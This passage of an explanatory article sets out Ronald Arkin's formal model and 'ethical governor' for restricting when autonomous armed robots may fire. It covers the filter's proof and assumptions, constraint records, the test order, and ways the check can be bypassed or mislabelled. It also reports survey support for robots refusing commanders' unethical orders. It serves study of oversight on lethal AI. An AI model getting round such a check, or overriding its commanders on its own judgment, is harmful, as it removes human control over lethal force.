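# Formal models of ethical control over lethal force in autonomous robots

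## How robots are controlled and what the law of war asks of them

Formal models of ethical control over lethal force are attempts to state, in mathematics or executable code, when an armed robot may fire and when its control system must stop it. These robots pick and attack targets without a person approving each shot. Work on such models dates largely from 2007, when Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), described robot behaviour as a mapping from what a robot detects to what it does. He added a component, the ethical governor, that checks each lethal action before it reaches the weapon. Other researchers have since built rival designs based on formal logic, exhaustive testing and simulated consequences.

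### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid control

Under reactive control, engineers give a robot a set of behaviours, each of which turns a percept (what the robot takes itself to have detected) directly into a response. A small tracked robot that patrols the fence of a supply depot at night, with a camera, a laser rangefinder and a gun, might turn right when an obstacle is close on its left, turn back towards the fence when it drifts away, and swing its camera round when it detects a moving figure. Several behaviours run at once, and some rule combines their outputs into one command to the motors. The robot holds little or no model of the depot, which makes it fast and fairly robust. If a driver leaves a lorry across the path, the robot steers round it, because the controller doesn't depend on the path being clear. But if a man steps behind the lorry, he no longer produces a percept, and a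 purely reactive controller keeps no record that he is still there.

Deliberative control instead starts from a model made up of a map of the depot, a list of facts about it (such as when each gate opens) and a goal. A planner searches through possible sequences of actions, uses the model to predict their results, and gives the robot a sequence that reaches the goal. Such a controller can follow an instruction like "visit every gate before midnight and keep off the fuel road", which no single reflex could satisfy. It can also allow for the man behind the lorry if the model includes him. But planning takes time, and the plan depends on the map being accurate. If the lorry arrived after the last update, the planned route runs through it, and the robot has to stop and plan again.

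A hybrid architecture runs a planner above a set of reactive behaviours. On the depot robot, the planner chooses the order of the gates. It also chooses which behaviours are active on each leg and what settings they use. The behaviours then deal with lorries, potholes and passers-by as they appear. Arkin's design is a hybrid.

If one of the reactive behaviours engages targets, a percept such as "combatant, fairly certain" can produce a proposal to fire in a fraction of a second, although the planner never considered that particular person. The shot may be unlawful even if the plan (patrol these gates, defend this depot) is lawful. So a designer must either constrain the reactive layer or make the robot wait while a slower process predicts what the shot would do.

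Whichever approach the designer chooses, the controller works only from what the robot perceives. Just Security's review of Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, points out that his account of the programming starts from the hypothetical that all the other necessary technologies already exist. Reliable recognition of people and objects is the largest of these.

### The legal principles

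The rules that the models encode are known as the laws of war, the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. They govern how people fight, whatever their reasons for fighting, and much of their text is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and later protocols. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, reduces them to four principles. One principle, humanity, prohibits inhumane weapons and treatment. For a robot, it affects the choice of weapon more than the decision to fire, which the other three principles address directly.

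Military necessity requires that force bring some military advantage. If the depot robot detects an empty van outside the fence, being able to hit the van is not a reason to do so.

Distinction, which Arkin calls discrimination, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. It also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are wounded. A lawful target can gain this protection within seconds by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. Both people and machines make mistakes in applying the principle. Even ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a group that campaigns for arms control on robots, grants that a reasonable reading of distinction cannot demand perfection from machines, since people are incapable of it, or forbid a responsible commander to take some risk of a mistake. Somebody therefore has to decide how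 much risk is acceptable. Arkin's model expresses that decision as a numerical threshold of certainty, below which the robot does not respond.

Proportionality is the hardest of the principles to define, and Arkin's wording differs from the treaty's. Arkin and colleagues describe it as using no more force than the objective needs. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in the passage that ICRAC quotes, forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, one small shell may satisfy Arkin's limit because it is the least force that will destroy a radio mast, but the treaty may still forbid the attack if the mast stands on the roof of a crowded clinic. To encode the treaty rule, a programmer needs estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and a way to weigh them against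 each other even though they have no common unit.

Military authorities, rather than treaties, set the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how forces may start or continue fighting in a particular operation. Military lawyers help write these rules, which can be stricter than the laws of war but cannot permit anything those laws forbid. For example, a commander may let a drone attack enemy vehicles only inside marked zones. Such rules are often easier to program than the law itself, because a zone can be specified with coordinates, while deciding whether civilian harm would be "excessive" requires judgement.

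Arkin also draws on the principle of double intention, which the political philosopher Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). It adds to the older principle of double effect, which, as Arkin and colleagues state it, holds that the death of innocent people in war is always wrong but excusable if the attacker did not intend it. Under double effect, a pilot who bombs a fuel store, knowing that the blast will kill the family next door, can plead that he was aiming at the fuel. Under double intention, the attacker must aim narrowly at the military target and also actively try to keep civilian deaths as low as possible, accepting the danger or difficulty this adds. The pilot might have to fly lower, within range of the guns, or come back when the house is empty. Arkin and colleagues treat this requirement as a standard above the legal minimum. Their scheme for rating autonomous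 weapons gives each system a number for how far it complies with the law, and an optional letter A if it also meets double intention.

Double intention ought to be easier to satisfy for a robot than for a soldier, at least where it requires the attacker to accept danger. The robot's owners risk losing only a machine, some time and perhaps the mission. Much of Arkin's optimism about armed robots starts from this point.

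### The Army Research Office project

Arkin developed his model in a project that the US Army Research Office funded from 2006 to 2009. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the grant was $300,000 over three years, with a survey planned for the first year, design for the second and a working prototype for the third. Arkin told the magazine that funding for the project was hard to win, and he received far less than for any of his earlier defence grants.

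The final report, Arkin's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes two tasks. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the general public thought about lethal robots. The other was to give autonomous robots what Arkin called an artificial "conscience", a set of limits on their actions that designers derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. An early paper from the project, Arkin and Moshkina's *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, distinguishes autonomous robots from robots that are extensions of the soldier. When a robot is an extension of the soldier, a human operator makes every decision about lethal force, and the ordinary ethics of weapons applies. An autonomous robot makes such decisions itself, within a mission that people have given it, and needs no human consent at the moment of firing.

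Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student on the project, and Arkin ran the opinion survey online in 2007. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, their full account of it, reports 430 usable responses. Some 54% of the respondents had experience in robotics research, largely because robotics newsletters and conferences were the easiest places to recruit. E-mails to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon brought in 13 replies. Respondents were self-selected, and the typical one was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots. The percentages therefore describe this group and not the general public.

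Within the group, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in war. When Moshkina and Arkin asked about roles such as sentry duty, reconnaissance and direct combat, an average of 51% accepted an autonomous robot. Acceptance fell to 33% when they asked about kinds of warfare and mentioned the taking of human life. They suspected that the wording caused the difference. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, cites a 2016 study in which Horowitz similarly found that opposition fell from 48% to 27% if the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

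Moshkina and Arkin also found that 59% of respondents agreed that a robot may refuse an unethical order from a human commander. The researchers concluded that people care more about a robot's ethical conduct than about human control of it. That is a lot to infer from the answer, because the question had already described the order as unethical, whereas a designer also has to worry about a robot that refuses a lawful order by mistake.

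### The hypothesis behind the project

The artificial conscience was meant to support a larger claim that autonomous robots could break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. Arkin sets out this hypothesis most fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects robots to behave better than soldiers under comparable circumstances, though not perfectly, and he thinks this would save civilian lives.

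Several of Arkin's reasons concern things a robot lacks. It has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when unsure what it has detected, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It has no anger and no wish for revenge. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information to fit what they already believe, which Arkin counts among the likely causes of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to gain better sensors than soldiers have and to combine information from more sources, faster. A robot that served alongside soldiers could also report their violations, which might deter some violations.

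Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Robots already lack fear, but it is only a prediction that they will be able to tell a farmer carrying a spade from a fighter carrying a rifle at dusk and from a distance. Arkin himself lists better discrimination between combatants and noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey that the US Army Surgeon General's office reported on in 2006. Army mental-health specialists questioned troops in Iraq between August and October of that year and, for the first time in their series of surveys, asked about ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, an Army press release (Harben, 2007), gives the sample as 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property, or by hitting or kicking someone, when there was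 no need. Soldiers who had high levels of anger or had seen heavy combat were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Arkin also reports that 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought noncombatants were owed dignity and respect, and that 17% of the troops thought every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent.

The exact figures are uncertain because published accounts of the survey differ. Arkin writes that 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, tabulate the same survey and find that only 44% would report it, so 56% did not say they would. They also report that 13% of soldiers damaged property needlessly, which is more than the 10% the press release gives for all mistreatment by soldiers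 and marines together. Different handling of blank answers might explain the gaps. Either way, the rates are high enough to support Arkin's modest premise that there is room for improvement.

Warner and colleagues also show that conduct in war can improve without robots. After the Army's mental-health team found much the same conduct in its 2007 survey as in 2006, a US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for all the soldiers under him. Their own officers and sergeants led 60 to 90 minutes of discussion built around clips from war films. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and about three months after the training. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and willingness to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The evidence is limited because the soldiers reported on themselves and the study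 had no untrained group over the same months for comparison. Still, if an hour or so of training can improve soldiers' conduct that much, the standard a robot must meet to be "better than soldiers" could rise too.

The survey and the models also largely cover different conduct. Most of the acts that soldiers admitted to were insults, blows and damage to property, while the models are about when to fire a weapon. The closest figure in Warner and colleagues' table is the 6% of soldiers in 2006 who said members of their unit ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, but it does not measure how often anyone fired unlawfully.

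The project did not test the hypothesis. A test would need to compare how often soldiers and robots commit violations in similar situations, and the project measured neither. For the second task, Arkin reports prototypes in MissionLab, his laboratory's mission software, where a simulated fixed-wing drone faced scenarios that the team had written. He declared all the project's goals complete, which is fair, because they did not include a comparison with soldiers. He was more guarded about the larger claim, and wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy* that it was "too early to tell whether this venture will be successful".

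## Arkin's 2007 model: behaviour as a mapping from percepts to responses

Arkin set out his model in a 117-page technical report in 2007. The mathematical part appeared again in a twelve-page conference paper, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin, 2008). In the report's conclusion, Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier's 2008 blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He had already used much of the notation in the 1990s to describe behaviour-based robots in general, and his laboratory had built working controllers from it. In 2007 he added a way to mark some of a robot's responses as lethal, and to separate the lethal responses that the law and the robot's orders allow from those they don't.

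### Stimuli, thresholds and responses

A stimulus s = (p, λ) consists of a perceptual class p and a certainty λ between 0 and 1. The perceptual class is the category the robot assigns to what it detects, such as "obstacle", "gate" or "combatant". When the depot robot's camera picks up a figure with a rifle near the fence, its perception software might output (combatant, 0.92).

Designers fix the list of stimulus classes in advance. If they include "combatant" and "vehicle" but leave out "person surrendering", the robot can't classify anyone as surrendering, however good its camera is. It will either label a man with his hands up as a combatant or send the controller no stimulus for him. The rest of the model, including the legal tests, works on these labels.

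A behaviour β maps stimuli to responses:

β: S → R

Here S is the set of all stimuli the robot can interpret, and R is the set of responses it can make. *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Briggs, 2010), a set of slides on Arkin's work for a course at Tufts University, gives a simple example with two stimuli and two responses. The behaviour maps "obstacle detected" to "stop" and "path clear" to "drive ahead".

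Arkin writes the threshold of certainty as τ, with a separate value for each perceptual class:

β(p, λ) = ø if λ < τ

β(p, λ) = f(p, λ) if λ ≥ τ

The symbol ø stands for the null response, and f can be any function. For example, a behaviour that turns the camera towards a moving figure might turn it faster as λ rises, while a firing behaviour might return the same command for every λ above the threshold.

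When one behaviour returns ø, the others keep running. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, suggest that a robot that is not certain enough about a target could use tactics to increase its certainty, instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". In the notation, such a tactic is another behaviour with a lower threshold for the same class. If the figure at the fence registers as (combatant, 0.60), a "move closer and look again" behaviour with τ = 0.50 responds, while a firing behaviour with τ = 0.90 returns ø.

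Somebody has to choose the thresholds before each mission. A higher τ for "combatant" means fewer shots at the wrong people but more fighters who get past, and there is no mathematical basis in the model for choosing one value over another. The model also takes λ as given, although Arkin and colleagues concede that accurate target discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations at the time.

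### Combining behaviours into one response

Arkin calls the single command that results from all the active behaviours the overt response, ρ. He writes the rule that combines them, the coordination function, as C, a letter he also uses for his set of legal constraints. With K in its place, his formula is

ρ = K(G ∗ B(S))

In this formula, S is the list of stimuli present at one moment, which is the robot's situation S_j. B is the list of active behaviours, so B(S) is the list of their responses. G is a list of gains, one number for each behaviour, and ∗ multiplies each response by its gain. The coordination function K then turns the scaled responses into a single overt response ρ.

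As an example, let the depot robot drive towards a gate due east of it while a lorry stands just south of its route. Each motion response is a pair of numbers, for east and north. The "go to the gate" behaviour returns (1, 0). The "avoid obstacles" behaviour returns (0, 1), which points north, away from the lorry. The planner has set the gains at 1 and 0.5, and K adds the results:

1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5)

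The robot therefore heads east and a little north, about 27 degrees off the straight line to the gate. If the planner raised the gain on avoidance to 2, the sum would be (1, 2) and the robot would head about 63 degrees north of that line.

Dellaert's Georgia Tech lecture slides, *Behavior-Based Control*, describe this kind of weighted sum as simple and fast to compute. Engineers can keep the same rule for every task and tune only the gains. But the sum can be a response that no single behaviour returned. If one behaviour returns (1, 0) and another returns (−1, 0) with the same gain, the vectors cancel out to (0, 0) and the robot stands still, which is usually a nuisance in a vehicle.

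The robot can also have a firing behaviour with a threshold of τ = 0.90 for the class "combatant". If the robot identifies the man at the fence as a combatant with certainty λ = 0.92, this behaviour returns "fire", because λ is above the threshold. At λ = 0.85, it returns ø. The motion part of the overt response is (1, 0.5) in both cases, so the robot drives along (1, 0.5) and fires in the first case, and only drives in the second.

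The robot can usually combine two directions into a third that it can take, but it can't combine firing commands this way because there is no action between firing and holding fire. If one behaviour returns 1 for "fire", another returns 0 for "hold", and K averages them, the result is 0.5, which a gun can't carry out. A programmer could round 0.5 up or down, but the rounding rule would then determine which behaviour prevails, and it would be better to make that decision openly.

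Averaging the aim would be worse. If one fighter were at a bearing of 30 degrees and another at 50, averaging the two firing behaviours would aim the weapon at 40, where a driver might be standing beside his lorry. Gains don't help much either, because doubling or halving the gain on "fire" has no clear meaning. Only a gain of zero has a clear meaning, since it switches the behaviour off.

Firing is therefore a discrete response, meaning the controller has to pick one option from a list. Some details of a shot, such as the exact point of aim, can vary continuously, but the release of the weapon can't. K can still add the motion vectors as long as it selects one weapon command instead of averaging them. Dellaert describes an older scheme that works by selection, Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which a higher layer of behaviours can replace a lower layer's input or switch off its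 output. Arkin's check on lethal force likewise blocks the shot completely. A check that only lowered the gain on the firing behaviour would weaken the command to fire, but the weapon might still carry it out as a full shot.

### Lethal, ethical and permissible responses

The set of all overt responses is P, which Arkin means as a capital rho. He divides it according to whether a response includes lethal force and whether that force satisfies the constraint set C, the machine-readable rules that programmers derive from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The divisions nest like this:

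- P: all overt responses
  - Non-lethal responses, such as driving, sounding an alarm or doing nothing: permissible
  - P_lethal: all responses that include lethal force
    - P_l-ethical: lethal responses that satisfy C: permissible
    - P_l-unethical: lethal responses that violate C: not permissible

In symbols, P_l-unethical = P_lethal − P_l-ethical, and P_permissible = P − P_l-unethical.

Here, "ethical" applies only to lethal responses and means that they satisfy C. Every non-lethal response is permissible, however much harm it does, so a robot that blocks an ambulance or flattens a fence stays within P_permissible. The designer also decides which responses are labelled lethal. Driving into someone at full speed could kill them, but it is permissible if the designer has labelled it as ordinary motion.

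The sets need two repairs before anyone can prove anything about them. One is to define them separately for each situation, because whether a response is ethical depends on the situation. "Fire at bearing 40" may be lawful while a fighter is shooting from that direction and unlawful two seconds later, when he has dropped his rifle, so the command can't be placed in or out of P_l-ethical without specifying the situation. Arkin indexes each response to a situation, but the names of the sets don't show this. It is clearer to write P_permissible(S_j) for the responses permissible in situation S_j, and to do the same for the other sets.

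The other repair is to apply C to the combined response ρ, because that is the response the robot will carry out. P_l-ethical is a set of overt responses, which K produces, but Arkin's definition, as Briggs reproduces it, applies C to the responses of individual behaviours before K has combined them. The two tests can give different results. For example, two firing behaviours might each propose one small shell at a different fighter in the same street. Each shell alone might stay within a limit on damage to the houses, while both together exceed it.

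### The constraint set and the closed-world rule

C contains the constraints c_1, c_2 and so on. Each is either a prohibition, which blocks a lethal response, or an obligation, which requires one. Prohibitions come from both the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement, because the laws of war limit force and don't require it.

Arkin wants C to cover the law and the orders for every situation that the robot can discern. He also forbids the robot to issue a lethal response in any situation that C does not cover. He calls this a form of closed-world assumption, a term from logic and databases. Under that assumption, a program treats anything missing from its records as false, so if a timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., the program concludes that there is no such train. Similarly, Arkin's robot treats a gap in C as a lack of permission to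 fire. Much ordinary law, by contrast, allows whatever no rule forbids.

The rule depends heavily on the word "cover", which Arkin doesn't fully define. Suppose a wounded man lies on a stretcher inside the depot fence, with a rifle still slung across his chest. C contains an obligation to engage armed men inside the fence but doesn't mention stretchers. On a weak reading, C covers this situation because it meets the condition of one of C's constraints, so the robot can fire. On a stronger reading, C covers a situation only if it takes account of everything in it that matters. The stretcher matters, so the robot must hold fire.

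The stronger reading is safer but hard to program, because the robot would need a standard for what matters that doesn't depend on C. A designer could approximate it by making the robot hold fire whenever it detects anything that no constraint mentions, but a stray dog or a wheelbarrow would then also stop it from firing. And if the perception software has no class for stretchers, the robot detects only an armed man inside the fence, so neither reading protects him.

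### The five requirements

Arkin gives five requirements, A to E, that the controller has to meet. (Requirement C shares only its letter with the constraint set.) In plain words they are:

- A. A lethal response can occur only in a situation that C covers.
- B. In every situation the robot carries out only permissible responses, which are either non-lethal or lethal and consistent with C.
- C. The design must deal with every unethical lethal response in one of three ways: turn it into the null response, replace it with an acceptable one, or prevent the controller from ever generating it.
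- D. A lethal response can occur only if at least one constraint from the rules of engagement obliges the robot to use lethal force in that situation.
- E. The constraints must be such that the robot complies with distinction and with proportionality, including the principle of double intention.

Requirement A restates the closed-world rule. On the weak reading of "cover", it follows from requirement D, because C covers any situation in which some obligation applies, so it adds something only on the stronger reading. Requirement C leaves engineers a choice of method. In his final report to the Army, Arkin recommends both suppressing unethical behaviour after the controller generates it and building the constraints into the behaviours from the start.

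Requirement D needs slightly tighter wording. As it stands, an obligation to use lethal force somewhere in the situation is enough. Suppose that the robot's orders oblige it to engage a fighter who is cutting through the fence, and that it proposes instead to shoot a second armed man who is walking away down the road. If no prohibition protects the second man, the obligation concerning the first would license the shot. The obligation has to apply to the particular response. With that change, the test for a lethal response ρ becomes:

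ρ ∈ P_l-ethical(S_j) if and only if no prohibition in C applies to ρ in S_j, and at least one obligation in C applies to ρ in S_j.

Prohibitions always override obligations, so a shot is unethical if both apply to it. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as inviolable and treat the obligations as aims that the robot pursues within those limits.

Under requirement D, permission alone is never enough for the robot to fire. In deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, whatever is obligatory is normally also permitted, but many permitted actions aren't obligatory. Military orders include both permissions and obligations. "Units may engage enemy vehicles in zone 2" is a permission. A soldier with that order can destroy a lorry, or let it go because it is heading home and it is better to keep his position secret. If a programmer encodes the order as a permission,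 it creates no obligation, so the robot can never fire under it. To make the order usable, the programmer has to encode it as the obligation "engage enemy vehicles in zone 2".

Requiring a positive reason for every shot is meant to restrain the robot, but it also pressures staff to turn "may" into "must", which changes what the commander ordered. Staff can reduce this effect by narrowing the condition, for example to "engage enemy vehicles in zone 2 that are moving towards the depot". But then the person who writes the condition exercises the discretion, days earlier and without seeing the vehicle.

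None of the five requirements makes the robot fire, though. Requirement D allows a lethal response only when there is an obligation, but an obligation doesn't have to produce one. A robot that never fired would meet A to D whatever its orders were. How often a rewritten "must" leads to a shot depends on the firing behaviours. If they generate a shot at every combatant above the threshold, as a designer might well arrange, the robot will take every shot the constraints allow, including those a soldier would have chosen not to take.

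Requirement E also differs from the others because it constrains the content of C. Suppose that C consists of a single obligation, "engage every person inside the fence", and no prohibitions. On the weak reading of "cover", a controller can satisfy requirements A to D with this C. Every shot at a person inside the fence falls in P_l-ethical, even if the person is a cook, a driver or a visiting child. Only requirement E excludes such a C, and the formalism can't check whether E is met, because the check would compare C with the laws of war, which don't appear in the formalism.

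Software can check the constraints for contradictions, such as a constraint that requires a shot in exactly the conditions where another forbids it. But a consistent set of constraints can still be wrong. For proportionality, C has to contain some computable substitute for the treaty's "excessive", perhaps a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each kind of target. Lawyers and commanders have to judge whether that substitute is faithful to the treaty.

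### A complete version of the condition

Arkin sums up the ethical goal of the controller in one line:

{∀ρ | ρ ∉ P_l-unethical}

Arkin and colleagues repeat the line in their 2012 paper and explain it as "any lethal response must not be unethical". The intention is clear, but the line isn't a complete statement. Curly brackets with a bar inside normally define a set. Read that way, the line defines the set of all responses outside P_l-unethical, which is the same set as P_permissible. A set is neither true nor false, so a controller can't satisfy or violate it.

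If instead the brackets have no meaning, the line reads "every response is outside P_l-unethical". That is a proper claim, but it means that no unethical lethal response exists. This is false for any robot with a working gun and a C that forbids some shots, since such a robot could fire into a crowded clinic.

The line leaves out the situation, and it doesn't distinguish between what the controller proposes and what reaches the weapon. With both added, the condition becomes:

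For every situation S_j that the robot can perceive, the response that reaches its actuators in S_j belongs to P_permissible(S_j).

The actuators are the motors and the weapon. A controller can meet this condition even if it proposes unlawful shots all day, as long as something stops them on the way. That something is a filter g, which takes the proposed response and the situation as its inputs:

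g(ρ, S_j) = ρ if ρ ∈ P_permissible(S_j)

g(ρ, S_j) = ø otherwise

To illustrate the filter, suppose the depot robot's C contains one obligation, to engage combatants inside the fence, and one prohibition, against firing at anyone within 100 metres of a clinic. The firing behaviour still has τ = 0.90, and the motion response is (1, 0.5) throughout.

| Where the man is | λ | What the controller proposes | What g returns |
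|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fence, 300 m from the clinic | 0.85 | Drive, no shot | The same, because the response is non-lethal |
| Inside the fence, 300 m from the clinic | 0.92 | Drive and fire | The same, because an obligation applies and no prohibition does |
| Inside the fence, 60 m from the clinic | 0.92 | Drive and fire | ø, because the prohibition applies |
| Outside the fence, 300 m from the clinic | 0.92 | Drive and fire | ø, because no obligation applies |

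Taken literally, ø would cancel the robot's movement as well as the shot. A ground vehicle can safely stop whenever a shot is forbidden, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so in practice ø has to mean something like "keep the motion and remove the shot". Arkin and colleagues also allow the robot to substitute a different acceptable response. A non-lethal substitute, such as a warning siren, is automatically permissible, but a lethal one, such as a smaller weapon, has to go through the filter too.

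The proof that g always returns a permissible response has only two cases. Take any situation S_j and any proposed response ρ.

If ρ is in P_permissible(S_j), then g returns ρ, which is permissible by assumption.

If ρ is not in P_permissible(S_j), then g returns the null response ø, which is always permissible. Because ø is non-lethal, it is not in P_lethal or its subset P_l-unethical(S_j), and P_permissible(S_j) contains every response outside P_l-unethical(S_j).

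In both cases the output is in P_permissible(S_j). Since S_j can be any situation and ρ any response, the restated condition always holds.

The proof holds however the controller arrived at ρ, even if its behaviours are badly tuned, full of programming errors, or produced by a learning algorithm in a form that nobody can read. Engineers can therefore concentrate on getting one small component right, which is much easier than verifying the whole controller. This is the main attraction of putting a check between the controller and the weapon, as Arkin's team later did in a running prototype.

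The result is also easy to obtain. A filter that returned ø for every lethal proposal would satisfy it, as would a robot with no ammunition. g is more useful than these because the first line of its definition lets permissible responses through unchanged. The proof shows only that the shots g lets through are permissible relative to C and to the situation as the robot perceives it, not that they are lawful in the ordinary sense.

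The proof rests on the following assumptions:

1. The situation S_j is whatever the perception software reports, so the result doesn't cover errors of perception.
2. C is fixed, and "permissible" means permissible under C as its authors wrote it.
3. Each constraint either applies or doesn't apply to every response in every situation, with no borderline cases.
4. The filter can work out the answer in time, before the robot has to act and before the situation changes.
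5. The designer has labelled every response that can kill as lethal.
6. Every command to the weapon passes through g, and nothing can go round it.
7. A null response is available in every situation, and it is non-lethal.
8. The software computes g exactly as defined, and the weapon does exactly what the output specifies.
9. It is enough to judge one response at a time, even where a series of individually permissible acts adds up to something that C's authors would have forbidden.

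## The ethical governor: a check between the controller and the weapon

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, turned the filter g into a working program, the ethical governor. They call it a "bolt-on" component because engineers can add it to an existing controller, even a purely reactive one, without rebuilding the rest of the system. The governor is named after James Watt's mechanical device for keeping steam engines within safe limits.

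In the formal model, g has access to the set of permissible responses, but the prototype has to work out whether each attack belongs to that set, using simulated percepts, a map and a list of constraints. The team built the prototype in MissionLab and tested it on a simulated drone armed with missiles and bombs. In one scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller proposes to attack them.

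### How the governor processes a proposed attack

The proposed attack first goes to the evidence generator, which also receives the robot's percepts, information about the target and mission details, such as the boundaries of the kill zones (the areas where the drone's orders let it attack). It converts these inputs into assertions, which are statements about the drone and its target. At the funeral, the assertions include that the target is inside a kill zone, is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), is close to a cultural landmark, and is "discriminated", meaning that the robot has identified it with enough certainty.

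The evidence generator posts the assertions on the evidence blackboard, a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads, and recomputes them every time a new response arrives. If a fighter drops his rifle between cycles, the assertions can therefore change, provided the perception software has a class for surrender.

The constraints use these assertions, not the numerical certainty λ. If the threshold for "combatant" is 0.90, certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 produce the same assertion. So the constraints can't require more certainty for a strike in a busy street than for one in an empty field, unless somebody sets a different threshold before the mission.

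Next, the constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints from memory and passes them to the constraint interpreter. The interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, matches the assertions against the constraints' conditions to determine which constraints apply. If the attack passes these tests, the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within a limit.

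The last part is the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the actuators. When it receives a suppression message, it removes the lethal part of the response. In the prototype, the drone then resumes its mission. The governor also reports to the planner which constraint caused the suppression, so that the planner or a human commander can choose another action.

Evaluation of the funeral attack ends at the interpreter, because attacks near cultural landmarks are prohibited and the team counted the cemetery as one. The permitter therefore suppresses the attack, and the drone flies on.

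### What a constraint contains

Each constraint is a record with several fields. The prohibition that stops the funeral attack has these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A statement that attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings, are forbidden |
| Activity | Active |
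| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The general format has one more field, a classification such as distinction or proportionality, which the governor uses to put the constraints in order.

The interpreter's decision depends on the type, the activity flag and the logical form. The origin and the descriptions are for people to read, for instance when an operator wants to know why the governor suppressed an attack. The software doesn't compare the description with the logical form, so if a programmer makes a mistake in the logical form, the operator could read a correct statement of the law beside a decision that breaks it.

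Even in this example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property itself, while the logical form is true of any identified target near a landmark. The constraint would therefore block an attack on soldiers firing mortars from the cemetery. It doesn't mention funerals, so it wouldn't protect the same mourners if they held the funeral in an open field.

The governor stores constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions from the laws of war, which seldom change and apply to every mission. Short-term memory holds the prohibitions and obligations from the current mission's rules of engagement. Changing long-term memory requires special "two-key" permission, so staff who add a kill zone for tomorrow's flight cannot accidentally weaken the protection of hospitals.

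The prototype uses propositional logic, in which each statement is a single unit that is true or false. The words "prohibition" and "obligation" are only labels on the record, so the interpreter doesn't need deontic logic, although the team's design diagram mentions it. But propositional logic can't refer to individual objects. If the drone detects two convoys, "TargetWithinKillzone" doesn't specify which one is in the kill zone, so the software has to consider one target at a time or risk applying evidence about one convoy to the other. Arkin and colleagues' 2012 account refers instead to first-order predicate logic, which can express "convoy A is in the kill zone" and "convoy B is not" as separate facts.

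### The order of the tests

The governor considers an attack only while the drone has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then applies four tests in this order:

1. The target must be sufficiently discriminated.
2. Every active prohibition must evaluate to false. If one is true, the governor suppresses the attack.
3. At least one active obligation must evaluate to true. If none does, the drone holds fire and continues its mission.
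4. The collateral damage estimator must find an acceptable weapon and release point.

We can write the whole decision as one formula. Let D mean that the target is discriminated, let F_1 to F_m be the active prohibitions and O_1 to O_n the active obligations, and let Q mean that the estimator has found an acceptable weapon and release point. The governor lets the attack through if and only if

D ∧ ¬(F_1 ∨ … ∨ F_m) ∧ (O_1 ∨ … ∨ O_n) ∧ Q

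where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

Arkin requires the rules of engagement to give a positive reason for every shot. The prototype governor implements this by permitting a shot only if at least one obligation applies to the target, as "enemy convoys must be engaged" applies to a convoy. The drone does not have to meet every obligation. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) might suggest otherwise, because it describes the governor as vetoing an action that leaves obligations unfulfilled.

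If a target that the drone identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm also has the drone notify friendly forces so that they can take him prisoner. But the governor reaches this step only after some prohibition has evaluated to true. If C contains no prohibition on attacking people who surrender, the governor goes on to the obligations, and someone who has surrendered may still count as an armed man in the kill zone.

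In the 2009 version of the algorithm, the line after "optimize proportionality" is "engage target", with no branch for a failed search. The accompanying text makes clear that the governor should suppress the attack in that case, and Arkin and colleagues added the branch in 2012.

### The search for a weapon and a release point

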